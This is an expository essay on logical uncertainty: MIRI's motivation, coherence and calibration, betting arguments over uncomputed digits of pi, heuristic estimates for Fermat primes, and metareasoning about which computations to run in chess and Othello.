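# Do intelligent and self-modelling agents need probabilities for logical facts?

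## What logical uncertainty is, and why it is said to matter for intelligence

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. In the standard example, someone understands every line of a computer program but doesn't know what it will output, because they haven't had time to run it. Philosophers have written about this kind of ignorance since at least 1950. From about 2014 it also became a research topic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers there thought that an intelligent machine would do most of its reasoning under logical uncertainty, and that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to do this well.

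Two of them, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, explained the idea in a 2015 report with the example of a box that has one chute going in and two coming out. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate contraption of ramps and levers, which takes a ball and eventually drops it out of one exit or the other. A person who does not know which machine is in the box cannot work out where the ball will come out. This is empirical uncertainty, uncertainty about how the world is, which only observation can remove. A person with the blueprints knows exactly which machine it is and how each part works, but if the machine is complicated enough, they still do not know where the ball will come out. This uncertainty is logical, and they could remove it by reasoning from the blueprints, given enough time, without observing anything new. The same box appears in the institute's research agenda, Soares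 and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014).

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) draws the same distinction. Someone who knows which program a computer is running might still be unsure of its output, either because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, or because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and they do not know the answer. Thinking alone can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty. Most real situations involve both. A poker player does not know which cards the opponent holds, which is empirical uncertainty, and may also not have worked out which hands those cards could make, which is logical uncertainty.

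### Why ordinary probability has no room for it

The obvious thing to do with the blueprints is to say "fifty-fifty" and get on with life. Standard probability theory does not allow it. Let φ stand for some true claim of arithmetic that nobody has checked, say that a certain remote digit of π is a 7. The argument takes two lines:

- Since φ is true, "if 1+1=2, then φ" is true as well.
- If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). So P(φ) is at least P(1+1=2), which is 1.

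The first line uses "if" in the logician's sense, in which a conditional is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. The conclusion is that a perfect probabilistic reasoner is as sure of the digit as it is that 1+1=2, whether or not anyone has computed the digit. This built-in assumption that the reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes is called logical omniscience.

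Updating on evidence by Bayes' theorem also assumes omniscience. To update on evidence e, one needs the probability of e given a hypothesis h, and LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* points out that this requires knowing what h implies. If a ball comes out of the box's top chute, how much this should raise one's confidence that machine number 17 is inside depends on whether that machine sends balls to the top. Someone who has the blueprints but has not examined them does not know this.

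The same page of the wiki on LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives an example of what goes wrong if a reasoner assigns 50% anyway. A gambler considers a bet on whether the googolth digit of π is odd (a googol is 10 to the power 100) and gives each answer a probability of one half. One of the answers is false, and in standard logic anything follows from a falsehood, including that the gambler wins a billion dollars. By this reasoning, the gambler has a 50% chance of a billion dollars, so the bet is worth at least half a billion, which nobody would pay. To avoid this result, the gambler needs some account of what happens in the impossible case. Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask in their agenda what an "impossible possibility" is, and what probabilities it would be reasonable to assign to such possibilities before doing any work.

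A probability distribution can assign a provable statement a probability below 1 if it ignores the logical relations between statements. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, asked anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers, and one of them objected that only coherent probability distributions force every provable statement to 1. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, conceded the point. One can name one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and leave the two unrelated, since the names are only labels, but the resulting distribution is no use for reasoning about φ.

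### Sentences and coherence

To make this exact, researchers replace the balls and chutes with sentences, which are statements in a formal language, such as "1+1=2" or "the program prg, given the input 7, outputs 0". They usually use the language of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One axiom is that adding 1 to a number never gives 0. A sentence is provable in PA if a finite chain of valid steps leads to it from the axioms. Sentences of PA can also describe programs, and Soares and Fallenstein note that one can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the ball leaves by the top chute. If a program eventually stops, PA can prove what it outputs, because a record of the run amounts to a proof, so the reasoner only has to do the work to find the answer. Soares and Fallenstein admit that it is unclear how much of a realistic agent's thinking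 this formalism captures, but call it a useful starting point.

An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. "The digit is a 7", for instance, may never get a higher probability than "the digit is odd". Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives three rules that are enough to generate the rest:

- A logical truth gets probability 1.
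- Equivalent sentences get the same probability.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

When φ is a logical truth, the third rule implies that P(ψ) and P(not ψ) add up to 1. The inequality in the two-line argument also follows. If φ implies ψ, then "φ and ψ" is equivalent to φ, so P(ψ) is P(φ) plus a nonnegative term.

The rule about equivalent sentences leads to omniscience. Once the axioms of PA have probability 1, every theorem is equivalent to a logical truth and so also gets probability 1, even if no one has proved it yet. Yuan also states a theorem, which he credits to Haim Gaifman, that shows what a coherent reasoner can still be unsure of. A model of PA is a mathematical structure in which its axioms hold. These models agree on everything PA proves but differ on some of the sentences it cannot settle. A coherent assignment that is certain of the axioms always amounts to a probability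 distribution over these models, where P(φ) is the chance that φ holds in a model drawn at random. Such a reasoner can doubt that PA is free of contradictions, because PA cannot prove this, but it cannot be unsure of any digit of π. Working mathematicians are in nearly the opposite position, since they are usually confident that PA is free of contradictions but unsure of digits of π they haven't computed or looked up.

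Coherence also doesn't describe how people change their minds about mathematics. A coherent reasoner can learn that PA is consistent and drop the models in which PA is inconsistent, but it cannot represent what happens when someone thinks for another hour, proves a lemma, and becomes more confident for that reason alone.

A bounded reasoner, one with limited time and memory, can be only roughly coherent. MIRI's *New report* (2014) introduced an early attempt at this by Paul Christiano, who identified the core technical difficulty as loosening the demands of logical consistency far enough for a limited reasoner to meet them while still letting it draw useful inferences. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate what "roughly" should mean with the sentences "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1". A reasoner that cannot run the program prg can still notice that prg has only one output, and from then on its probabilities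 for the two sentences should add up to no more than 1. Requiring only that the reasoner become coherent eventually, given unlimited time, is much too weak, because it could then give 100% to both sentences until it computed the answer.

### Calibration

A reasoner is calibrated if about a fraction p of the claims it gives probability p turn out true. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) uses the familiar example of weather forecasting, where 30% of the events a forecaster calls 30% likely should happen in the long run. In mathematics, if a reasoner gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" for many remote digits of π, about a tenth of those digits should be 7s.

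A reasoner's probabilities can be coherent with every logical relationship it has noticed and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a reasoner knows that each decimal place of π holds exactly one digit, and at every place it gives 91% to the digit 7 and 1% to each of the other nine. These probabilities add up to 100%, as they should. But about a tenth of the digits computed so far are sevens, so only about a tenth of its 91% claims come true. A fully coherent reasoner would know the digits and avoid this mistake, but all actual reasoners can make it because they respect only the logical relationships they have noticed.

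Even a fully coherent forecaster can be poorly calibrated on empirical matters, although Dawid proved that such a forecaster is certain in advance of being well calibrated. A forecaster who corrects later forecasts for a poor record gives up coherence. Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be immune to miscalibration, and Oakes (1985) pointed out that none can be.

A calibrated reasoner can also be incoherent. Suppose that for each of many remote digits, a reasoner assigns 40% to each of three claims: the digit is odd, the digit is even, and the digit is 0 or 1. If all digits occur equally often, these claims are true 50%, 50% and 20% of the time, which averages to 40%, so the reasoner is perfectly calibrated. Yet its probabilities for "odd" and "even" add up to 80%, when they should add up to 100% because every digit is one or the other.

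If the odd and even forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, putting 40% on each gives a penalty of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and putting 50% on each gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, whether the digit is odd or even. Under scoring rules of this type, every incoherent forecast scores worse than some coherent one in all possible circumstances. This is a real argument for coherence, but using it requires knowing which circumstances are possible. That is trivial for odd and even, whereas for the outputs of two long programs it may be as hard as running them.

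The two properties are not equally attractive to people who care about safety. One of the Open Philanthropy reviewers wrote that a system that misses some class of patterns could be perfectly safe so long as it is calibrated and stays suitably unsure of what it cannot prove. The reviewer thought a system with only a guarantee of eventual coherence might be dangerous, because with finite computing resources nothing stops it from being certain of things it has not proved. Soares did not dispute this, but answered that the research aimed for basic understanding, not perfection. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported one method that respects logical relationships between sentences and another that learns how often sentences of a given kind are true, and said that getting both at once had proved difficult.

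### The claim about intelligence

Soares and Fallenstein explain why they think logical uncertainty matters in their 2015 report: "General intelligence, at the human level, mostly consists of reasoning that involves logical uncertainty." Their three examples are reasoning about the output of a computer program, the behaviour of other actors, and the implications of a surprising observation.

Uncertainty about the program is purely logical. Uncertainty about other actors, such as the poker player, is mixed. It comes partly from not knowing what the other person wants or has seen, and partly from not having worked out what someone with those wants and that information would do. Uncertainty about how to explain a surprising observation is logical too, although it looks empirical. The observation has already happened, and working out which of one's theories it fits is a matter of deduction, usually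 more than one can finish.

The abstract of the 2015 paper, included in MIRI's announcement *New report*, makes a milder version of the claim, that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty. This is almost undeniable, but it is weaker than it seems. A mechanic listening to a rattling engine mostly lacks facts about the engine. The mechanic also hasn't worked out everything the known facts imply, so the case involves some logical uncertainty, but it does not follow that handling that uncertainty is what makes a good mechanic. The examples show that logical uncertainty is everywhere, but not how much of the difficulty of thinking is due to it.

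The case is stronger for an agent that has to think about itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, so he can only be unsure which game it is. He knows how each game would respond to any sequence of button presses, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. That world includes her and is larger than she is, so she cannot hold a complete model of it in her head. The classical theory of rational choice describes Alexei, but every real agent is in Emmy's position and has to leave some consequences uncomputed. For example, simulating herself in full to find out what she will decide would take Emmy at least as long as deciding.

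Soares and Fallenstein go further and say that if a system is to become superintelligent by modifying itself, its reliability will depend on this kind of reasoning, because it must judge how its proposed replacement will behave when it knows the replacement's program but not what that program will do.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

A reader can accept all of this and still doubt that intelligent agents need probabilities for logical facts, or that AI researchers need a theory of those probabilities. Those further claims need different evidence.

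The *behavioural claim* is that any capable bounded agent must act sensibly under logical uncertainty. An agent supports this claim if it makes decent choices when it can't finish the full calculation, and better ones when it has more time. A capable agent that never needs to act under logical uncertainty, because all its problems are small enough to solve outright, would be evidence against it. A noughts-and-crosses program can solve all its problems outright, but hardly anyone would call it capable in the relevant sense. The main risk is that the claim becomes true by definition, so "sensibly" needs an independent measure, such as money or games won.

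The *representational claim* is that such an agent must hold calibrated, roughly coherent probabilities for logical facts. To hold them, the agent must have some quantity, in itself or in its reports, that rises and falls with how likely a statement is to be true, and its choices must depend on that quantity. It isn't enough that an observer could describe the agent this way. To support the claim, one could look for such a quantity, compare it with how often the statements are true, check that it is consistent with relationships like the one between prg(7)=0 and prg(7)=1, then tamper with it and see whether performance drops. A proof that any agent without such a quantity must lose something it cares about would be stronger support. A capable agent that had no such quantity, or had wildly miscalibrated numbers that did it no harm, would count against the claim.

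A program can behave sensibly without assigning probabilities to logical facts. For example, a program may need a prime number of about a hundred digits. It picks a number at random, tests it, and picks another if the test fails. Whether a number is prime is a fact of arithmetic, which the program has not determined before the test. The procedure is still reasonable, though it never estimates the chance that the number is prime.

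A defender of the representational claim can reply that the odds are implicit in the behaviour. In the box example, if there is already a tray under the likelier chute, a second tray costs $1, and a lost ball costs $10, then buying the second tray makes sense whenever the less likely chute has more than a 10% chance of getting the ball. An agent that buys it is acting *as if* it believed that. But this shows little about what the agent believes, because an agent with the rule "always use two trays" does the right thing for every probability from 10% up to 50%, even if it has no opinion about the odds. The reply is stronger when the situations are more varied. With thousands of different boxes and a different price for each tray, no fixed rule will do well, and a successful agent must have some internal way to distinguish the 5% boxes from the 30% ones. Even then, whatever distinguishes them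 need not be coherent from one box to the next unless the agent faces choices that link the boxes. So whether good behaviour forces an agent to have probabilities seems to depend a great deal on what it has to do.

The last claim, the *theory claim*, is that people need a theory of such probabilities in order to build or trust advanced AI. Building and trusting are separate matters, and the proponents themselves gave up most of the claim about building. Soares and Fallenstein accept in their agenda that generally intelligent systems might arrive before anyone understands highly reliable reasoning, and they consider this a danger. Soares wrote in 2016 that practical advanced systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". He expected them to face problems that require managing uncertainty under heavy deductive limits, and he thought a theory would make it easier to design systems whose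 reasoning people understand in a principled way. He was sceptical that anyone could make such reasoning robust without that understanding. Failures that a theory would have predicted and that testing missed would support the claim about trust. The evidence against it would be a record of systems that people had made dependable by testing and repair alone.

The behavioural claim can hold without a theory, since people were good at choosing which conjectures to work on for centuries before anyone wrote down rules for logical probability. The theory claim could also be right even if the representational claim is wrong, and the prime-hunting program is a small example. By the prime number theorem, a number near N has a chance of about 1 in ln N of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so at a hundred digits roughly one number in 230 is prime. The program works without that figure.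 The programmer might use it to predict that the loop will finish in reasonable time, although they could have learned much the same by running it a few hundred times.

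## Betting on a digit of pi that nobody has computed

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage published a short paper on difficulties in the theory of personal probability, which he had done much to build. In this theory, a probability is a person's degree of belief, as shown by the bets they are willing to make. One difficulty was that someone who had to risk money on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether anyone could improve the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

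When asked for a digit of π far beyond any that a computer has reached, most people readily give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%. Yuan points out that they do this even though nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π. The probability of 10% is plainly sensible, but the standard argument for having probabilities at all rules it out.

### Where the betting argument breaks

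The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. A person names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if some statement is true, and must buy or sell the ticket at that price, whichever a bookmaker prefers. The price is the person's probability for the statement. If the prices break the laws of probability, and only then, the bookmaker can choose trades that make money whatever happens. For example, if someone prices "the digit is odd" at 40 cents and "the digit is even" at 40 cents, the bookmaker buys both tickets for 80 cents and collects $1.

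"Whatever happens" here means under every way of marking statements true or false that respects logic. Hosni and Landes (2023) build the laws of probability on such markings in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*.

Suppose the remote digit is a 3, and the person prices each of the ten digits at 10 cents. The prices add up to $1, as they should. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the ticket on 3 for 10 cents and collects $1. The bookmaker also sells the other nine tickets for a total of 90 cents and pays out nothing, which brings the profit to $1.80. The digit logically has to be 3, so the person was certain to lose this money. Taken literally, the argument implies that the 10-cent prices are as irrational as the two 40-cent ones.

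The two traps seem different, because the victim could have spotted the first by adding two numbers, while the second needs a computation that the victim hasn't done. Knowledge gives a bookmaker the same advantage in ordinary betting. Hosni and Landes cite the mathematician Émile Borel's point that it makes sense to be unsure about a coin that has already landed, as long as one hasn't looked. A bookmaker who has peeked at the coin will beat anyone who prices heads at 50 cents, but that doesn't make 50 cents a foolish price. The betting argument is persuasive only when the bookmaker knows nothing relevant that the victim doesn't. The theory allows for this with coins by treating both faces as possible until someone looks, but it treats only the true digit of pi as possible, so the bookmaker's computation doesn't count as extra knowledge.

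It is clearer why 10% is a good price if the bookmaker is as ignorant as the person. Suppose each digit fills about a tenth of the remote places. Against this bookmaker, someone who prices every digit at 10 cents breaks even over many places. Someone else picks a digit at random each time, prices it at $1 and prices the rest at zero. One time in ten, these are the prices the theory requires. But the ignorant bookmaker can sell this person the $1 ticket, which usually pays nothing, and take the other nine for free, for an average profit of $1.80 a place. Against a bookmaker who knows the digits, both people lose an average of $1.80 a place. So pricing every digit at 10 cents instead of guessing saves $1.80 a place against the ignorant bookmaker and loses nothing extra against the expert. This is a good defence of 10%, though it relies on how often the digits occur, which coherence does not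 determine.

### Binding a person only to what they have noticed

The betting argument does not depend on classical logic. Hosni and Landes credit the logician Jeff Paris with showing this, by proving that many other logics have their own versions of coherence. So one can keep the argument and change what counts as possible, as several authors have in effect done for mathematics.

The British statistician I. J. Good was writing about the problem by 1950. He held that a probability can change through thought alone, with no new observation, and he called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". In his view, the laws of probability bind a person once that person has seen how the statements are related. The hundred-digit number from the prime-hunting program is an example. Before any testing, its chance of being prime is about 1 in 230. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding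 that its last digit is odd doubles the chance to 1 in 115. Finding that 3 doesn't divide it raises the chance by half, to 1 in 77, and ruling out 5 and 7 as divisors raises it to about 1 in 53. The chance changes even though nobody has observed anything new about the world and the number was prime or composite all along.

On Good's view, a person must keep revising their probabilities but may stop early if more thought would take too much effort, which Savage's theory didn't allow for. Good's view doesn't specify the starting probability. In the example, the prime number theorem gave the starting figure of 1 in 230 and simple counting gave the revisions, but most open questions in mathematics have no such theorem.

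The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same journal that year with "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows, and he allowed that someone can know one fact, know that it implies another, and still not know the second. The laws of probability then apply only to the implications the person has recognised. Someone who sees that "the digit is a 7" implies "the digit is odd" must not price a bet on the first higher than a bet on the second. They can still price the bet on 7 at 10%, because they don't know the result of the computation that would settle it.

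The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's article, gives an example of the kind of learning this allows. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. A correct formula would have to pass this test. Corfield supposes that the person had assigned a 10% probability to the formula being wrong but still passing. The probability of a pass was then 50% + 10% = 60%, so the person's new confidence in the formula is 50/60, or about 83%.

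Hacking also noticed a gap in the betting argument that is not specific to mathematics. The argument concerns the prices a person posts at one time, but it does not show that the person must update those prices by Bayes' theorem after learning something. That requires a further assumption, which Hacking called the dynamic assumption, and Corfield's 83% depends on it.

Hacking's account puts few constraints on a person who notices very little, and it is hard for others to tell what someone has noticed. Haim Gaifman, in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, instead starts from a limited stock of sentences and counts a proof only if every step of it belongs to the stock. The probabilities have to be coherent only with respect to those proofs. If the stock contains the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", along with the statement that exactly one of them is true, then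 assigning 10% to each is coherent. If all the steps of the computation are added to the stock, the same probabilities become incoherent. Gaifman's proposal is more exact than Hacking's and doesn't depend on knowing what a person has noticed, but someone has to choose the stock, and a person's real abilities may not match any neat list of sentences.

Another way to save the argument is to limit the bookmaker's computing resources. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) discusses arbitrage among traders with such limits. Garrabrant and colleagues turned a related idea into the criterion of logical induction, which requires only that no efficient trader with limited losses can make unlimited gains.

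None of the three repairs determines which numbers the person should pick. The miscalibrated reasoner who gives 91% to the digit 7 and 1% to each of the others satisfies Hacking's and Gaifman's conditions just as well as someone who gives 10% to each. Even when some of the numbers have been chosen on other grounds, coherence often allows a range of values for the rest. Hosni and Landes give the exact limits for two statements with probabilities x and y. The probability that both are true must lie between x + y − 1 (or zero, if that is larger) and the smaller of x and y. Someone who gives one conjecture 80% and another 70% may therefore give any probability from 50% to 70% to both being true.

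### A constant has only one coherent price

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, three statisticians and philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, took up Savage's puzzle in "What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?" (2012). They returned to it in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), where they described the challenge as representing uncertainty so that a person can learn merely by thinking or computing.

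Their argument uses de Finetti's own version of the betting game. A person posts a fair price P(X) for an uncertain quantity X. An opponent then chooses a number b, positive or negative, and the person receives b(X − P(X)). The prices are incoherent if the opponent can choose bets that cost the person at least some fixed amount in every possible state of the world. Most quantities differ from state to state, so a bet that loses in one state may win in another. A mathematical constant has the same value c in every state, so the person always receives b(c − P(X)). Unless the price is exactly c, the opponent can make this negative by choosing the sign of b. Let X be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't. The only coherent price is then 0 or 1, whichever is correct, and a person who posts a price of 10% can be made to lose whether or not the digit is a 7.

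A person can't escape the loss by having opinions on fewer things, because one price on one constant is enough to lose. De Finetti's game already lets a person price a few quantities without pricing all the statements one could build from them.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also examine Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who knows the whole problem and passes on only part of it. If the assistant says only that a card holds a digit from somewhere in π, the card could hold any digit, and a probability of 10% is coherent. But the statistician knows which place the digit comes from and has to ignore it. That breaks the principle of total evidence, the rule that one's probabilities should take account of everything one knows.

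They propose admitting that such prices are incoherent and measuring by how much. A rate of incoherence is a guaranteed loss divided by some measure of the size of the bets. If the measure is the face value of the ticket, a 10-cent price on "the digit is a 7" has a rate of 0.1 when the digit is not a 7 and 0.9 when it is. This makes incoherence a matter of degree, which helps in describing a reasoner as "roughly" coherent. But the person in Savage's puzzle can't tell which of the two rates applies without computing the digit.

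If this argument is right, a 10% doubt about a digit is not an ordinary personal probability. It may still be an excellent guide to betting, but the theorems that justify ordinary probabilities do not apply to it, because they assume coherence. Hacking could answer that the argument's list of possible states reflects the standards of someone who has finished all of mathematics, and that 10% is coherent by the standards of the person placing the bet. This dispute is partly about the word "coherent". Both sides can accept that 10% is a sensible price and that the classical argument does not justify it. A case for giving an agent probabilities of this sort therefore needs other support, such as a good record over many similar questions.

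### The billion-dollar bet

LessWrong illustrates the objection from explosion with a gambler who gives 50% each to the googolth digit of π being odd and being even. According to the objection, one of these claims is false and therefore implies everything, including that the gambler will win a billion dollars. The gambler should then give at least 50% to winning the money, because a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it.

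The argument works just as well for any other payout. The same steps give at least a 50% chance that the bet pays exactly a billion dollars, at least a 50% chance that it pays exactly one dollar, and at least a 50% chance that it pays nothing. Only one of these can happen, yet their probabilities add up to at least 150%, so the argument can't be a guide to what the gambler should expect. It does show that the gambler's numbers break a law of probability. The inconsistency between Q and the billion-dollar payout can be repaired either by raising the probability of the payout to 50% or by lowering the probability of Q to zero. Computing the digit would lead to the second repair.

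Deriving the billion from Q requires a proof that Q is false, which here means working out the googolth digit of π. Anyone who had done that would already have dropped their credence in Q to zero, so the gambler never believes Q at 50% while holding a chain of reasoning that leads from Q to the money. On Hacking's account this answers the objection, because credences don't have to respect implications that nobody has drawn.

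Even without computing anything, the gambler can tell that one of the two parities is false and implies everything, and so knows that the 50% prices break the law somewhere. The remaining defence is that the gambler doesn't know which statement the bad implication starts from, and so can't tell which price to change. That seems a good enough reason to leave both prices at 50%. But accepting it means accepting that a sensible person can knowingly hold incoherent prices, as Seidenfeld and colleagues maintain.

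### Where mathematicians get their numbers

Mathematicians often form opinions about unproved statements by analogy. Corfield traces the study of this to George Pólya, who proposed that a statement becomes more likely when an analogous one turns out to be true. Corfield also quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional spaces are spheres. According to Morgan, experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston proposed a much broader conjecture that included it. Thurston's evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, yet most experts came to believe both. Grigori Perelman proved both in work he posted in 2002 and 2003.

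Nobody in this story needed a probability, and any they gave would have been hard to defend. MacFie, whose model gives fair bets on unproved statements, accepts that some subjectivity would be unavoidable in "semi-rigorous proofs", the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's term for results that are very probably true but not certain.

One can do better with prime numbers. Fermat numbers have the form F_k = 2^(2^k) + 1, and the first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are all prime. Pierre de Fermat believed that every Fermat number is prime, but in the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler showed that F_5 = 4,294,967,297 is 641 × 6,700,417. *Mathematical methods in solutions of the problems from the Third International Students' Olympiad in Cryptography* (2017) reports that F_5 to F_32 are all known to be composite, and gives the modern conjecture that all later Fermat numbers are too. The first undecided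 case was then F_33, which has about 2.6 billion digits.

How likely is it that there is another Fermat prime? The simplest estimate treats F_k as if it were a random number of its size, with a chance 1/ln F_k of being prime. *Primes Generated by Recurrence Sequences* takes this way of reasoning about Fermat primes from a textbook by Hardy and Wright. The logarithm of F_k is very nearly 2^k × ln 2, so the chance for F_33 is 1/(2^33 × 0.693), or about 1.7 in 10 billion. Each later Fermat number has half the chance of the one before, so the whole infinite sum is twice the first term:

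1/(2^33 ln 2) + 1/(2^34 ln 2) + … = 1/(2^32 ln 2) ≈ 3.4 × 10^−10

This is the expected number of further Fermat primes. An expected number this small is practically equal to the probability that at least one exists, so that probability is about 3 in 10 billion.

However, Fermat numbers are not random. They are all odd, which alone doubles the estimate. A restriction on their prime factors matters much more. When k is 2 or more, every prime factor of F_k leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2^(k+2), so F_33 can't have a prime factor below 2^35, about 34 billion. Ruling out all the smaller primes, as with 3, 5 and 7 for the hundred-digit number, multiplies the chance that F_33 is prime by about 43 and brings the total for all later Fermat numbers to around 15 in a billion.

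However, Boklan and Conway (2016), in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, suggest that primes of this special form are more likely than ordinary primes to divide a Fermat number. Taking the main properties of Fermat numbers into account, they put the chance that F_k is prime at no more than about 4/2^k. From F_33 on, these bounds add up to 1/2^30, a little under one in a billion.

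The three totals differ by a factor of more than 40, depending on which facts about divisors are included. The difference would not affect any practical bet, but leaving out such facts can matter a great deal elsewhere. Mersenne numbers have the form 2^p − 1, with p prime. The plain estimate gives each one a chance of about 1/(p ln 2) of being prime, and it predicts fewer than four primes for exponents below 10,000, when there are actually 22. If p is odd, every prime factor of 2^p − 1 must be larger than 2p, and *Primes Generated by Recurrence Sequences* corrects for the smaller primes that this rules out. With that correction, and with each chance capped at 1, the prediction is about 23. The prime factors of Mersenne numbers also have a special form, but the corrected estimate fits without any reduction for it. This is some reason to take the figure of 15 in a billion for Fermat numbers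 as seriously as Boklan and Conway's lower one.

We can't tell from the Fermat numbers which estimate is best. For the first five, the plain 1/ln N rule predicts about two primes and gives a chance of about 1 in 300 that all five are prime, as they are, but we shouldn't expect the rule to be accurate for numbers as small as 3 and 5. For the 28 numbers from F_5 to F_32, it predicts 0.09 primes. None of them is prime, which is consistent with the rule but also with having been certain from the start that there were no more Fermat primes.

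## Choosing what to compute in chess and Go

A chess player knows the rules and can see the whole board. With best play on both sides, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and the rules alone determine which. The player may be uncertain about what this opponent will do, which is an empirical question, but any uncertainty about which move is best against perfect play is logical. The same is true of Go.

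A chess player can reduce their uncertainty with little effort by looking a few moves further down one line, unlike someone who has to set odds on a remote digit of π. The player doesn't have time to examine every line, so they have to decide which to examine and when to stop.

I. J. Good applied his evolving probabilities to this problem. Someone at the board might give White a 60% chance of having a forced win, find that a sacrifice works, and raise the probability to 80%. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) credits Good with proposing in 1968 that a chess program should choose its next piece of analysis by how much that analysis is likely to improve the final decision. J. E. Matheson independently had the same general idea that year. Good later used "Type II rationality" to describe agents that solve this problem optimally before they act.

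### What a look ahead is worth

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, worked out a version for game-playing programs. Their general approach, called rational metareasoning, treats a computation as an action with a cost and a benefit. A computation has no effect on the board, so it can only help by changing which move the player makes. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines its value as the expected improvement in the decision, minus the cost of computing. If the player has time for only one more computation, this is

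value of computation = (expected value of the best move afterwards) − (value of the best move now) − (cost of the time)

Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Move A is worth 0.55, and the player has nothing more to learn about it. If the player examines move B, it will turn out to be worth either 0.70 or 0.30, with equal chance. B is worth 0.50 on average, so without examining it the player would choose A and get 0.55. After examining B, the player switches to it half the time and otherwise stays with A, for an average of 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.625. Examining B therefore raises the average score by 0.075, before subtracting anything for the time it takes.

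If the true chance of 0.70 is only 10%, the average after looking is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.565, so looking gains just 0.015. Suppose the time spent looking takes away 0.03. A player who wrongly believes the chance is 50% will look, and will lose 0.015 on average. The opposite mistake is worse here, because a player who believes 10% when the truth is 50% will skip a look that would have gained a net 0.045.

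Many errors in the probability make no difference, though. If the penalty for looking is 0.03, looking is worthwhile whenever the chance that B's value is 0.70 lies between 20% and 88%. Below 20%, B is too unlikely to be good to justify looking, and above 88%, the player should just play B. Someone who says 50% when the right figure is 30% still makes the right choice. As with the trays under the box, accuracy matters more when a program makes many such decisions with different penalties.

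Russell and Wefald tested the idea on the board game Othello, where their program played against one using alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs for decades. Alpha-beta search explores a tree of moves and replies, assumes that each side picks what is best for itself, and skips any branch that provably can't affect the result. For example, once it has found one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. Both programs scored positions the same way, and Russell and Wefald's won soundly while examining significantly fewer positions.

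To limit the calculation, their program valued each step as if it would be the last before moving. They showed that this assumption does not hold in general. If it takes two looks at B to overturn A, neither look could change the move on its own, so the program values both at zero and stops. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) also points out that the method needs the probabilities of a computation's possible results, which may be hard to get.

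### What an ideal thinker would do

Hay and colleagues studied a simplified version of the problem. An agent must choose one of several options, and can first run simulations that give noisy evidence about how good each option is. The best policy maximises the expected value of the option finally chosen, minus a fixed penalty c for each simulation.

They proved that the best policy's average number of simulations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. If perfect information would improve the decision by 0.1 and each simulation subtracts c = 0.001 from the payoff, the best policy runs at most 100 simulations on average. But there may be no limit on the number it runs on a single occasion. Suppose one move wins half the time, and another wins either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal chance. Each simulated win for the second move doubles the odds that it is the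 better one, and each loss halves them. A win and a loss therefore cancel out, and if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is still worthwhile after them. In an unlucky run, the best policy can simulate for so long that the total subtracted exceeds what the decision was worth.

Hay and colleagues also showed that a program can't always rank computations by giving each option a priority of its own, because the value of examining one option depends on what else is available. In their example, the first option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Learning the value of either subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If there is also a third option worth 0, the agent should examine the first option first. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, since it can take the third if the second turns out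 to be worth only 0.25.

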